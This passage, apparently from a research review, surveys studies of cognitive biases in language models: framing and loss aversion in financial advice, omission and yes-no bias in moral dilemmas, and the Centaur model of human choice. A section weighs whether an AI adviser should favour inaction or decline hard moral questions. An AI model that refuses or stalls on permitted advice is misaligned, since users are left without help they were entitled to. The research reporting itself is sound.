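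More thinking can also make a model overcorrect. People who know an outcome tend to overstate how likely it had seemed beforehand, which is called hindsight bias. Jhang told models an outcome, then asked them to set it aside and judge its likelihood from the situation alone. Gemini 3.8 Flash gave lower estimates than when it hadn't been told the outcome, by 1.9 points at its low thinking setting and 4.0 points at its high one. It seems to have corrected for a bias it didn't have, and to have corrected more when it thought for longer.

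The comparison with slow thought also assumes that the written reasoning produces the answer. Kraishan cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models usually didn't mention the hints that had influenced them. If an anchor can affect the answer without appearing in the reasoning, the model has no chance to correct for it there, however long it reasons.

None of this makes the models very different from people. Tversky and Kahneman reported in 1974 that paying people for accuracy, which ought to encourage careful thought, did not reduce anchoring. Kraishan's result counts against the idealised view that enough deliberation cures any bias, but human deliberation doesn't fit that view either.

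## Framing, losses and choices about money

A number mentioned before a question is sometimes evidence about the answer, so it can be reasonable to move an estimate towards it. When only the wording of a choice changes, a different decision can't be justified in this way.

### The disease problem

In Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, 72 percent of people chose to save 200 of 600 people for certain over a gamble with a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. When the same two options were described by how many people would die, only 22 percent chose the certain one.

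Both programmes save 200 people on average, so the averages don't settle the choice. Expected utility theory, the usual norm for risky choices, lets people decide for themselves how much they value each outcome. It requires them to give each outcome a single value, multiply it by its probability, and choose the option with the highest total. If u(n) is the value of n survivors, preferring A to B means

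u(200) > ⅓ u(600) + ⅔ u(0)

and preferring D to C means

u(200) < ⅓ u(600) + ⅔ u(0)

No set of values satisfies both lines, though a cautious person's would satisfy the first and a bold person's the second. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50 percent of people (72 − 22) would have switched from the certain programme to the gamble after reading the other version.

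Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, notes the psychologist David Mandel's objection that the effect largely disappears once researchers account for how people read the numbers. "200 people will be saved" can mean at least 200, and "400 people will die" can mean at least 400. If people read the numbers that way, A is better than C, so switching makes sense.

Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 version, which is about money, leaves less room for this objection. In the first case, you receive $1,000, then choose between a sure $500 more and a 50 percent chance of $1,000 more. In the second, you receive $2,000, then choose between a sure loss of $500 and a 50 percent chance of losing $1,000. Both cases offer a choice between a sure total of $1,500 and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Most people took the sure amount in the first case and gambled in the second.

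### Losses and long shots

Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory explains the switch by assuming that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, rather than by total wealth, and that each additional dollar gained or lost matters less than the one before. A sure gain of $500 then feels better than an even chance of gaining $1,000, while a sure loss of $500 feels worse than an even chance of losing $1,000.

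The theory also includes loss aversion, which means giving losses more weight than equal gains. Consider a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100. It gains $5 on average, but for someone who minds losing a dollar twice as much as they like winning one, it is worth

0.5 × 110 − 2 × 0.5 × 100 = −45

so they turn it down. Probability weighting is the tendency to treat small probabilities as larger than they are. A 1-in-1,000 chance of $5,000 is worth $5 on average, but if it feels like 3 in 1,000, it seems worth $15. The same person would gladly pay $5 to avoid a 1-in-1,000 chance of losing $5,000, which is why people buy both lottery tickets and insurance.

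### Sixteen questions for twelve models

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) put these three problems and 13 others to twelve models, three each from OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and Meta's Llama families. They chose a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one from each family, all released between 2022 and 2024. Each model answered every question 100 times. Six questions were about preferences (what someone wants) and ten were about beliefs (what someone thinks is true or likely).

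They coded an answer as rational if it fitted expected utility theory and Bayes' rule, as human-like if it made the usual human mistake, and as "other" if it did neither. In the $1,500 problem, taking the sure amount both times counted as rational and switching as people do counted as human-like. Gambling both times counted as "other", although it is also consistent.

These are the results for the large models on the preference questions. Each cell gives the percentage of human-like answers, then the percentage of rational ones.

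| Question | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,500 problem, as gain and as loss | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 0 / 100 |
| Coin toss for $110 or −$100 | 0 / 100 | 66 / 34 | 88 / 12 | 0 / 100 |
| 1-in-1,000 chance of winning or losing $5,000 | 0 / 92 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 28 |
| Five-minute drive to save $5 | 81 / 19 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| Urn with a known or unknown mix of colours | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
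| $100, or $110 a day later | 0 / 100 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 93 / 7 |

In the driving question, people are more willing to make the trip when the $5 comes off a $15 calculator than a $125 one. In the last question, they take $100 today over $110 tomorrow, but wait the extra day when both payments are a month away. The models saw both versions of such questions in one prompt, with an instruction to treat them separately, and still often gave different answers to the two versions.

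The models did much better on questions about beliefs, which included the hospital problem, the Linda problem and Wason's cards. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave mostly rational answers to all ten questions, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to eight, and Llama 3 70B to five. But GPT-4 made the human mistake in all 100 runs of one question. That question asks whether it is easier to guess the majority colour after 9 draws from an urn of 10 beads or 15 draws from an urn of 100, when each bead is put back after it is drawn and both urns have the same proportions of colours. The correct answer is the large urn, because only the number of draws matters.

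On preference questions, the newer large models were 27 percentage points more likely than the older models to give human-like answers and 23 points less likely to give rational ones. On belief questions, the newer models were 41 points more likely to answer rationally. Large models differed from small ones in the same directions, though the 22-point rise in human-like preferences could be due to chance. Compared with GPT models, Gemini models were 23 points less likely to answer preference questions rationally, and Llama models were 25 points less likely to answer belief questions rationally.

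This contrast rests on only six preference questions. The size comparison is also doubtful for OpenAI's models, because it treats GPT-4o as a small version of GPT-4. OpenAI hasn't published either model's size, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than GPT-4 on the general benchmark that Bini and colleagues list.

Some of the human-like answers may not be mistakes. In the urn question, the $20 prize is for drawing a red ball in one case and a black ball in the other, and people choose the urn with 50 balls of each colour both times. If they strictly prefer it both times, they imply that the other urn is probably less than half red and also less than half black. But someone who thinks red and black are equally likely in the other urn has no reason to prefer either urn. The question didn't allow "either" as an answer, and choosing the known urn twice wouldn't lower their chance of winning.

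The coin toss has a similar weakness. Someone who values total wealth by its logarithm, a standard way to model caution, should accept it only if they have more than $1,100, but the question gives no figure for the model's wealth. The $1,500 problem is much better evidence of irrationality, because switching answers is an error whatever the model's attitude to risk.

### Charts, forecasts and requests to be rational

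Bini and colleagues also gave the six models that could read charts two tasks closer to real investing. In one, the models had to predict the next values of a random series from a chart. The smaller models overestimated how much the past would persist, as people do, while the larger models' forecasts for the next step were close to correct. When forecasting five steps ahead, however, the larger models also overestimated persistence. Telling them what kind of random process produced the series made their short-term forecasts worse, although the same information doesn't affect people's.

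In the other task, the models saw the price charts of 1,000 stocks and decided how much to invest in each. People are drawn to stocks that rose on days that stand out. The larger models' investments shifted toward these stocks compared with the smaller models', and Bini and colleagues count this shift as more human-like. However, adding up their coefficients gives a positive total effect only for Claude 3 Opus. The total is about zero for GPT-4 and slightly negative for Gemini 1.5 Pro, so those two were closer to people than their smaller counterparts were but didn't show the human preference.

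Telling the models in one sentence to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility raised the share of rational answers by 4.3 percentage points on preference questions and 3.3 points on belief questions. Asking them to answer as real-world retail investors lowered it by 3.9 points on preference questions.

Longer instructions didn't add to this benefit on the three prospect-theory questions. Steps for calculating expected utility made no reliable difference, and a summary of prospect theory with a warning to avoid the mistakes it describes reduced rational answers by 29 points. Bini and colleagues suggest that the extra information overloaded the models. It's also possible that the models copied the typical human choices described in the summary, despite the warning.

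### Other tests of framing

In *A Manager and an AI Walk into a Bar* (2025), Chen, Kirshner and colleagues ran 18 bias tests on 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, using standard wordings and two business settings. They reported that the answers mirrored human biases in almost half of the experiments. GPT-4 was more accurate than GPT-3.5 on problems with a mathematical solution but more biased on preference problems, the same contrast that Bini and colleagues found.

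But neither model's choices on the disease problem changed systematically with the wording. GPT-4 consistently preferred the certain programme. It also preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of $4,000, and a sure loss of $3,000 to an 80 percent chance of losing $4,000. Among people, 80 percent chose the sure gain and 8 percent the sure loss. Both of these choices about money by GPT-4 fit an ordinary dislike of risk. Chen and colleagues call its choice of the sure gain irrational because the gamble is worth $3,200 on average, but this treats a preference for safety as an error.

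GPT-4 made a clearer mistake with a raffle ticket that had a 2.08 percent chance of winning $70, making it worth about $1.46 on average. It almost never recommended buying the ticket for $2, but always recommended keeping it when a friend offered $2 for it. Both choices are between the ticket and $2, so the advice should be the same. Reluctance to overcharge a friend can't be the whole explanation, because the same effect appeared in the business versions.

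Keshavarz, Seagraves and Sirmans tested far more models in *Artificially Biased Intelligence* (2026). According to LeCompte, in *AIs Only Human?*, they gave 48 models 25 pairs of prompts for each of 11 biases. One example describes a bond as having either a 90 percent chance of keeping its investment-grade rating or a 10 percent chance of losing it. Schmitt (2026), in *Testing how AI makes investment-related decisions*, reports that the models were much more likely to recommend an investment when the prompt described it positively. They were also averse to losses and influenced by money already spent, though Chen and colleagues found no strong evidence of the sunk-cost bias.

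The two studies don't necessarily conflict on framing. The bond question describes a single investment by its good or bad side, while the disease problem offers a choice between a certain outcome and a gamble. A model could resist one kind of framing but not the other. Newer models in the 48-model study were more averse to losses, which fits the results of Bini and colleagues, but less prone to framing and anchoring. So newer models don't seem to be getting more human-like on every preference question.

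Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, found large framing effects in some more recent models. They wrote four scenarios like the disease problem, about an outbreak, a reserve fund, a storm and a wildfire, and gave each one in both wordings. The models had to answer with a single letter. In some runs they could first read up to four of seven cards about the options, covering matters such as cost, timing and side effects. These are the percentages of safe choices:

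| Model | No cards: gain wording | No cards: loss wording | Four cards: gain wording | Four cards: loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 38 | 100 | 96 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 59 | 100 | 94 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98 | 28 | 100 | 90 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97 | 70 | 98 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84 | 5 | 99 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83 | 23 | 100 | 34 |

Without cards, the gaps between wordings ranged from 27 to 79 percentage points, compared with 50 for people in the original disease problem. All were in the human direction, unlike the reversed framing effect that Kraishan reported. The cards greatly reduced the gap for most models, but this doesn't show that information removes framing effects, because most of the cards counted against the gamble and so gave the models a good reason to choose the safe option under either wording. And GPT-4o-mini's gap was slightly larger with four cards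 than with none.

None of these models reasoned in writing before answering, which may matter a great deal. Chandramouli and Gernand cite a 2026 study of 20 models by Ge and colleagues, in which the wording of risky choices affected conversational models but not reasoning models. This is more encouraging than Kraishan's result, where extra thinking did not reduce bias. A possible explanation is that the reasoning models convert both descriptions into the same final outcomes, which takes only a subtraction.

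Wording can have an even larger effect when other people's choices matter. *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (2026) gave 82 models two logically equivalent versions of a voting problem in which individual and group interests conflict. The models chose one particular option 4.3 percent of the time when the wording emphasised individual risk and 68.8 percent of the time when it emphasised cooperation. The study used only one pair of prompts, so other wordings might well produce a much smaller difference.

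### Why preferences and beliefs differ

A belief question usually has an answer that someone can calculate. Textbooks explain it, and developers can reward it in training. Most preference questions have no such answer. Taking the sure $500 and gambling are both fine, so the mistake appears only when someone compares a model's answers to the gain and loss versions of the same choice. A person who rates one answer at a time can't see it. If raters prefer certainty when they read about gains and gambles when they read about losses, they will approve both answers, even though the two are inconsistent.

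Bini and colleagues similarly suspect that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models answer belief questions correctly. This idea fits earlier studies, cited in *CogBias*, in which models trained to follow instructions were sometimes more sensitive to whether a choice was worded as a gain or a loss. But all twelve models, including the older ones, had some training on human feedback, so it can explain the change between generations only if the newer models' training used it more, or in a different way.

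Contamination might also contribute. Articles about the hospital problem explain why the smaller hospital is the right answer, while articles about the $1,500 problem are more likely to describe what most people choose, since neither choice is wrong by itself. A model trained on both could look rational about beliefs and human about preferences without being able to reason well about either.

Models can be inconsistent even on questions that have a right answer. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models with up to 70 billion parameters on questions in law, medicine and finance. Their consistency across framings and phrasings could be close to zero even when their average accuracy was moderate. A model that gets a financial question right in one wording may therefore get it wrong in another.

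### What a financial adviser should take from the client

An adviser should take into account a client's own attitude to risk. Suppose two clients both value wealth by its logarithm. One has $2,000 and the other has $50,000, and each can take either a sure $3,000 or an 80 percent chance of $4,000. The gamble is worth a sure $2,816 to the poorer client, who should take the $3,000. It is worth a sure $3,175 to the richer client, who should gamble. An adviser that always maximised the average payoff would wrongly tell the poorer client to gamble, and one that always preferred certainty would wrongly tell the richer client to take the $3,000.

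A model's risk preferences are a poor substitute for the client's, even when the model is consistent. *The emergence of economic rationality of GPT* (Chen and Liu, 2025) reports that GPT's choices about how to spend a budget were more rational than people's but less varied. If a model gives similar advice to clients who want different things, that advice will be wrong for some of them.

An AI adviser shouldn't copy human errors that leave clients worse off by their own standards, even if the clients make the same errors. If it recommends a bond described as having a 90 percent chance of keeping its rating, it should also recommend that bond when told it has a 10 percent chance of losing the rating. It shouldn't ignore base rates, expect a trend to continue without good reason, or hold on to a bad investment because of what the client has already spent. When it has all the information needed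 to value a share, last year's price shouldn't change its estimate.

Loss aversion is harder to classify. A client who would be miserable if their savings fell has a good reason to choose safer investments. But what counts as a loss depends on the reference point. If savings rise from $50,000 to $60,000 and then drop to $55,000, the client has lost $5,000 since the peak but gained $5,000 since the start. An adviser can ask how much money the client needs and how large a fall they could tolerate, then describe every option by the total it would leave. This takes the client's dislike of losses into account without letting the choice of reference point determine the advice.

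Telling a model to imagine that it is the client is probably riskier than giving it the client's goals and limits as facts and leaving it in the role of adviser. In *Calibrating Behavioral Parameters with Large Language Models* (2026), giving models investor profiles strongly increased their loss aversion, but also their anchoring and their tendency to expect trends to continue. All three reached or exceeded the benchmark values.

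Models' advice also needs checking for framing effects. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), summarised by Chandramouli and Gernand, gave seven models sets of high-stakes questions that stated the same probability as a gain or a loss. The type of recommendation changed in about a third of the sets, usually to or from an uncertain answer and seldom to the opposite advice.

CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) tested remedies on nine OpenAI models, sending each one 900 prompts about ten investment scenarios. Defining framing bias in the prompt did little to reduce the bias. The best remedy was to have a person rewrite the prompt to include both the positive and the negative description. For example, the person would tell the model that a bond has a 90 percent chance of keeping its rating and a 10 percent chance of losing it.

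## Preferring inaction and answering "no" in moral dilemmas

People also ask models for moral advice, where there is no agreed norm for which choice is right. Researchers can still test whether a model's answers depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as how the question is worded.

Omission bias means preferring harm from inaction to equal or lesser harm from action. For example, someone might refuse a vaccine that kills 1 person in 100,000, even though the disease it prevents would kill 2 in 100,000. *Action and inaction in moral judgments and decisions* (Jamison, Yay and Feldman, 2020) repeated a classic 1991 experiment on omission bias with 313 people and got the same result.

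Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, found a stronger omission bias in models than in people. Most of the models also had a yes–no bias, a tendency to answer "no" whichever option "no" stands for.

### One dilemma asked four ways

404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates the difference between omission bias and yes–no bias with a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. When asked whether you leave the call to help, a model with either bias tends to answer "no". If the question is instead whether you stay on the call rather than help, a model with omission bias answers "yes", because staying requires no action. A model with yes–no bias answers "no" again, which contradicts its first answer.

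A model that consistently chooses to stay may simply think that the call matters more. To rule this out, the story also has to change so that helping requires no action. Suppose the call hasn't started and you are already sitting with your roommate. These invented figures show how often a model with both biases might choose to help:

| | Helping is the "yes" answer | Helping is the "no" answer |
|---|---|---|
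| Helping means leaving the call | 30% | 50% |
| Helping means staying where you are | 70% | 90% |

The model helps on average 40 percent of the time when helping requires action and 80 percent when it doesn't, so its omission bias is 40 points. It helps 50 percent of the time when "yes" means helping and 70 percent when "no" does, so its yes–no bias is 20 points. A general preference for helping would raise all four figures without changing either difference.

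### People and models on the same dilemmas

In their first study, Cheung and colleagues compared how a representative sample of 285 Americans and four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) responded to 22 dilemmas. The models either gave advice or answered as if they were people. Thirteen of the dilemmas set the greater good against a moral rule, in areas such as assisted suicide. The other nine set self-interest against the good of a group, for instance in saving water during a drought.

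The models were more altruistic than people on the group problems and endorsed inaction more often on the moral dilemmas. *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025) reports that the models preferred inaction whether or not acting would break a moral rule. This suggests that the preference didn't come only from following moral rules strictly, which would also favor inaction because those rules mostly forbid actions.

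404 Media reports the size of the effect for questions about helping others, such as whether to quit a job that you hate but that helps many people. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required action. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but 99.25 percent of the time when it didn't. A likely explanation is that the models' altruism and their preference for inaction offset each other when helping required action and reinforced each other when it didn't. A test that used only questions where helping requires action would have missed this difference between the models and people.

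The second study, with 474 people, reworded the dilemmas so that "yes" and "no" swapped meanings. The omission bias appeared again, and most of the models leaned towards "no". An earlier version of the paper, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, reports that GPT-4o was the exception.

The third study, with 491 people, adapted everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where users ask strangers whether they have behaved badly. Rewording the question shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, while the models' shifts ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 points. Even the most consistent model was about twice as sensitive to the wording as people were.

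The lean towards "no" isn't limited to moral questions. People tend to agree with survey statements whatever they believe, but Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models lean towards "no" in English, German and Polish, whether "no" means agreeing or disagreeing. This error is therefore unlike the human one, whereas models' omission bias exaggerates a bias that people also have.

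In the last study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The chatbot version showed both biases, but the base model and a version trained on psychology experiments did not, which suggests that chatbot training introduced them. The comparison covered only one family of models, and a base model that answered more or less at random would also show neither bias.

### What "Case 1" and "(A)" can change

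Sensitivity to wording can also mislead researchers about a model's values. Takemoto (2024), in *The moral machine experiment on large language models*, gave four models up to 50,000 dilemmas each in which a self-driving car's brakes fail and the model must choose who dies by answering "Case 1" or "Case 2". Takemoto concluded that most of the models, like people, preferred to save humans over pets and larger groups over smaller ones.

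Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, first reproduced the results for one of these models, Llama 2 7B. They then changed only the labels, to "(A)" and "(B)". The model had previously leaned towards "Case 1", but it now chose "(B)" in almost every valid answer, which reversed nearly all its apparent preferences.

A preference for a label shouldn't look like a moral preference if each kind of option appears equally often under both labels. Takemoto's data weren't balanced in this way. Of the 8,375 pairs that compared men with women, 75 percent listed saving the men as Case 1, so a model that always answered "Case 1" would seem to favour men. Swerving always had one label and continuing ahead always had the other, so the data couldn't distinguish a preference for inaction from a preference for a label.

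Oh and Demberg balanced the data and tested four open models with 16 versions of the prompt. The changes included swapping the options, using different separators and ending the instruction with a question mark. These are some of the results:

| Model | Choices that changed with "(A)" and "(B)" | Choices identical in all 16 versions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 53.2% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.3% | 0.01% |
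| Llama 3 8B | 36.4% | 1.3% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19.8% | 12.6% |

When one case killed people and the other spared everyone, the largest model chose correctly 99 percent of the time with the original labels and 94 percent with the letters. Oh and Demberg conclude that it can follow the instructions but can't reason reliably about competing moral values.

That conclusion is too strong for some of the comparisons. When pairs differed in only one respect, Llama 3.1 70B failed to make the same choice across three versions of the prompt 16 percent of the time for humans against pets, 22 percent for larger against smaller groups, and 70 percent for men against women. Three coin tosses disagree 75 percent of the time, so the model was close to guessing about men and women. The inconsistency about pets and group size is harder to excuse, because a model that values men and women equally has no reason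 to choose either, and a label can then decide the matter without revealing a moral mistake.

Oh and Demberg showed that Takemoto's method can't establish what a model values. But they ran the 16 versions only on open models, so they didn't measure how much GPT-4's choices depend on the labels.

### Newer models

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, repeated the yes–no test on ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, mostly with Cheung and colleagues' dilemmas. The study made 1.35 million calls to the models, but its main results rest on 18 dilemmas. Each model had to say whether it approved of an action and, separately, whether it opposed it.

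If a model says "no" to both questions, it may be avoiding the word "yes" or choosing whichever option comes last in "yes or no". Huang separated these effects by also writing "no or yes". With "yes or no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 without thinking supported an action 91 points less often when support required a "yes" than when it required a "no". Huang's breakdown implies a gap of 49 points when "no" came first. The effects of the word and its position are then

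word: (91 + 49) ÷ 2 = 70 points

position: (91 − 49) ÷ 2 = 21 points

The exact figures are uncertain because the scoring program couldn't read about a fifth of this model's answers. The model might also answer "no" to both questions because it neither approves nor opposes, which isn't a contradiction. But when Huang rewrote the whole question to ask about the opposite action, as Cheung and colleagues had done, the gap grew to 96 points for this model and from 74 to 94 points for Claude Haiku 4.5.

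Other models were much more consistent, and a few leaned slightly towards "yes". Reasoning reduced the gap by 70 points for Sonnet 4.5, 31 for Haiku 4.5 and 28 for Opus 5. But GPT-5.4-mini went from a gap of 1 point without reasoning to leaning towards "yes" by 19 points at low effort and 11 at high effort. So the bias towards "no" still exists, but it is no longer typical of leading models.

A model can also pass the usual test and still have a bias. On that test, GPT-5.6-Luna without reasoning had a gap of only 8 points, which could be chance. But when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with "A" and "B", and varied which letter meant which answer and which came first, Luna favoured the affirmative answer by 42 points. It tended to approve when asked whether it approved and to oppose when asked whether it opposed. This preference fell to 13 points, no longer distinguishable from zero, when Huang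 rewrote the whole question, so it may have more to do with the words "approve" and "oppose" than with agreeing in general.

The wording mattered most when a model's separate ratings of the two options were close. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) also found that instability was concentrated in ambiguous cases. The study collected 129,156 judgements from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. For 37.9 percent of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the story was told from another point of view. Some of those flips may be reasonable, since people who describe their own conflicts often leave out facts that count against them.

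There is less evidence about omission bias in newer models, and some of it suggests the opposite tendency. In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from a group of people but kills one person on another track. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* asked two OpenAI models 1,000 times each whether to pull it. GPT-4o answered "yes" 41.5 percent of the time and "no" 30.7 percent, while the reasoning model o1-mini answered "yes" 99.2 percent of the time. But the trolley problem is so famous that these answers may reflect discussions of it in the models' training data, and they don't show how a model would advise someone about a roommate or a job.

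### Which answers are mistakes

Whether preferring inaction is a mistake depends on the moral theory. For a utilitarian, who judges acts by their consequences, it makes no difference whether someone dies because you acted or because you didn't. Many other moral philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it. On their view, refusing to kill one person to save five can be right. Calling the preference a "bias" therefore means taking a side in an unresolved dispute.

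This defence doesn't explain everything the models did. The distinction between doing and allowing harm gives no general reason to avoid acting, yet Cheung and colleagues found that the models preferred inaction even where acting broke no rule. The distinction also can't explain why a model would be twice as likely to choose the altruistic option when that option requires no action. People's choices hardly changed across those stories, even though some of the stories may have differed in other morally relevant ways.

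These theories differ on whether you should leave the call, but under any of them it is a mistake to answer "no" both when asked whether you are staying and when asked whether you are leaving, since only the wording has changed. A researcher can therefore count the yes–no bias as an error without first deciding which choice is right.

However, the two questions have to be real opposites, like "Do you leave?" and "Do you stay?", since you will do one or the other. The answer to both "Must you leave?" and "Must you stay?" can correctly be "no", because you may be free to do either.

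Asking models what they would do, instead of asking for a "yes" or "no", avoids much of the problem. Huang had models answer in their own words, then used two other models to classify the answers. Both classifiers found a clear choice in 97.5 percent of 23,035 responses, and they never assigned the same response to opposite choices. The choices also agreed well with the models' ratings of the options. This is a better way to study a model's moral views, but it doesn't show that chatbot users are unaffected by the yes–no bias. Users often ask questions like "Should I leave?", which favour one option in a way that Huang's open question didn't.

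### Whether a cautious adviser should favour inaction

An adviser who knows only one side of a story may have good reason to recommend doing nothing yet. Suppose an irreversible act has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Acting now is worth 2 units on average:

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

If waiting a week costs 1 unit but reveals which outcome would follow, you can act only when it will do good:

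0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5

Waiting is better than acting now, even though acting now is better than never acting. A chatbot will often be in this position, because it usually hears from one person and can't check the facts. *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* suggests judging a bias by how well it works in practice, and by that test some preference for inaction could be worth keeping.

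The argument depends on the act being hard to undo and on the person learning something by waiting. If no new information will come, waiting in this example only loses 1 unit. Doing nothing can also be the riskier choice, such as when someone is deciding whether to report a danger at work. A cautious adviser would therefore recommend inaction only in some cases. Cheung and colleagues' results look more like a general preference for inaction, though the researchers didn't test whether it was stronger for irreversible acts.

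Caution can't justify the yes–no bias either. A model that answers "no" to "Do you stay?" is recommending action, so whether the bias favors caution depends on how the question is worded.

Models can be cautious without presenting inaction as the right answer. They can ask for missing facts, or say that the decision is close and explain what it depends on. Oh and Demberg would prefer current models to decline hard moral choices and warn the user that they can't answer, as another Llama 2 model usually did. A user who gets no answer may still do nothing, but the model hasn't recommended it.

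## Centaur, a model trained to choose as people do

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents Centaur, a language model trained to make the choices that people make in psychology experiments, whether or not those choices are right. Unlike most of the models described so far, Centaur is explicitly meant to reproduce human errors. Psychologists disagree about what it would prove if a model like this matched human behavior.

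### Ten million choices written out as text

The training data, called Psych-101, come from 160 experiments in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The researchers rewrote each experiment by hand as plain text, with one document per participant. Each document contains the instructions, then everything the participant saw, chose and was told, in order. In one example from Binz and colleagues, the participant chooses between a sure 3 points and an 80 percent chance of 4 points, and the text records that they pressed the key for the sure 3. Other experiments involve playing slot machines with unknown payoffs, remembering letters, or predicting the weather from tarot cards.

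Binz and colleagues started from Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion weights. They kept those weights fixed and added 0.15 percent as many new ones. Training adjusted only the new weights, and only to make the participants' recorded responses more probable, so Centaur learned to predict choices rather than write instructions. One pass through the data took about five days on a single processor.

### Scoring a model on human choices

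Each time Centaur predicts a choice, it has the participant's earlier choices in front of it and gives a probability to every option. The score is the negative log-likelihood, averaged over T choices:

−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T) ÷ T

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to whatever the person actually chose first, and so on. Lower scores are better. Suppose 70 percent of people pick the worse of two options. A model that gives that option a probability of 70 percent scores

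−(0.7 × ln 0.7 + 0.3 × ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61

while a model that puts 99 percent on the better option scores

−(0.7 × ln 0.01 + 0.3 × ln 0.99) ≈ 3.23

Tossing a coin would score 0.69, so the second model is far worse than guessing. If the models were instead scored on answering the question correctly, the ranking would reverse, with the second model right 99 percent of the time and the first 30 percent.

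A model can score below 0.61 here only if it has information about the individual, not just the group's percentages. If the same 70 percent of people pick the worse option every time, one earlier choice shows whether a person is among them, and the score for later choices can fall almost to zero. Much of the argument about Centaur is over how heavily it relies on such earlier choices.

### New people, new stories and new tasks

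Binz and colleagues trained Centaur on data from 90 percent of the participants and tested it on the rest, as well as on experiments that were not in Psych-101. They compared it with the original Llama and, where they could, with specialised cognitive models, short formulas such as prospect theory that psychologists wrote for one kind of task.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
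| New participants, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task, new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – |

Centaur's score of 0.44 means that it typically assigned a probability of about 64 percent to the option the person chose, compared with 56 percent for Llama and 57 percent for the specialised models. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

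For the new story, the researchers used a task in which people choose a vehicle, arrive somewhere and look for a reward. Psych-101 includes a version with spaceships, and the new version used magic carpets. In the slot-machine test, the specialised model did little better than guessing, which would score ln 3, or about 1.10. Its settings came from a task with two machines, so the wide gap is partly due to how badly they transferred to three.

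The logical reasoning questions were based on the Law School Admission Test, which normally offers five answers. If these did too, assigning each answer a 20 percent probability would score ln 5, or about 1.61, slightly better than Centaur. Training on human choices clearly improved Llama's predictions, but they may still have been no better than chance. Binz and colleagues also report good results on six other kinds of new experiment, including moral decisions and economic games.

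Learning to imitate people didn't make Centaur generally worse at finding right answers. Its scores on standard machine-learning benchmarks held steady or improved. But Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, found that smaller models did get measurably worse when trained on the same data.

### Whether Centaur uses the instructions

A model could predict choices well without information about the task, because many people repeat their last choice or alternate, and a model can learn such habits from the choices alone. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, found that Centaur could beat specialised models without a task description, and that it did badly on other tasks when they removed the earlier choices.

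Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, went further on the four tasks that Centaur predicts best. They deleted the instructions in one condition and replaced them in another with an instruction to always output the letter J. Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks. When the prompt contained only the earlier choices, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial statistical cues and doesn't truly understand instructions.

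The false instruction is weaker evidence than it seems. The people in the data had read the real instructions, so they pressed other keys as well as J. Anyone asked to predict their next key from their earlier choices would soon notice that they weren't following the false instruction, and would ignore it too. A fairer test would have Centaur make the choices itself from the first turn. Centaur also did significantly worse in all three altered conditions than with the original text, so it was using some of what Liu and Ding removed.

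Oh and Gobet examined the same question in 27 experiments, using eight models with between 0.6 and 14 billion weights that they had trained on Psych-101. They measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing survived when they removed part of the text:

(ln k − score with altered text) ÷ (ln k − score with full text)

where k is the number of options and ln k is the score for guessing. With two options, a score that worsens from 0.44 to 0.48 leaves (0.69 − 0.48) ÷ (0.69 − 0.44), or 84 percent.

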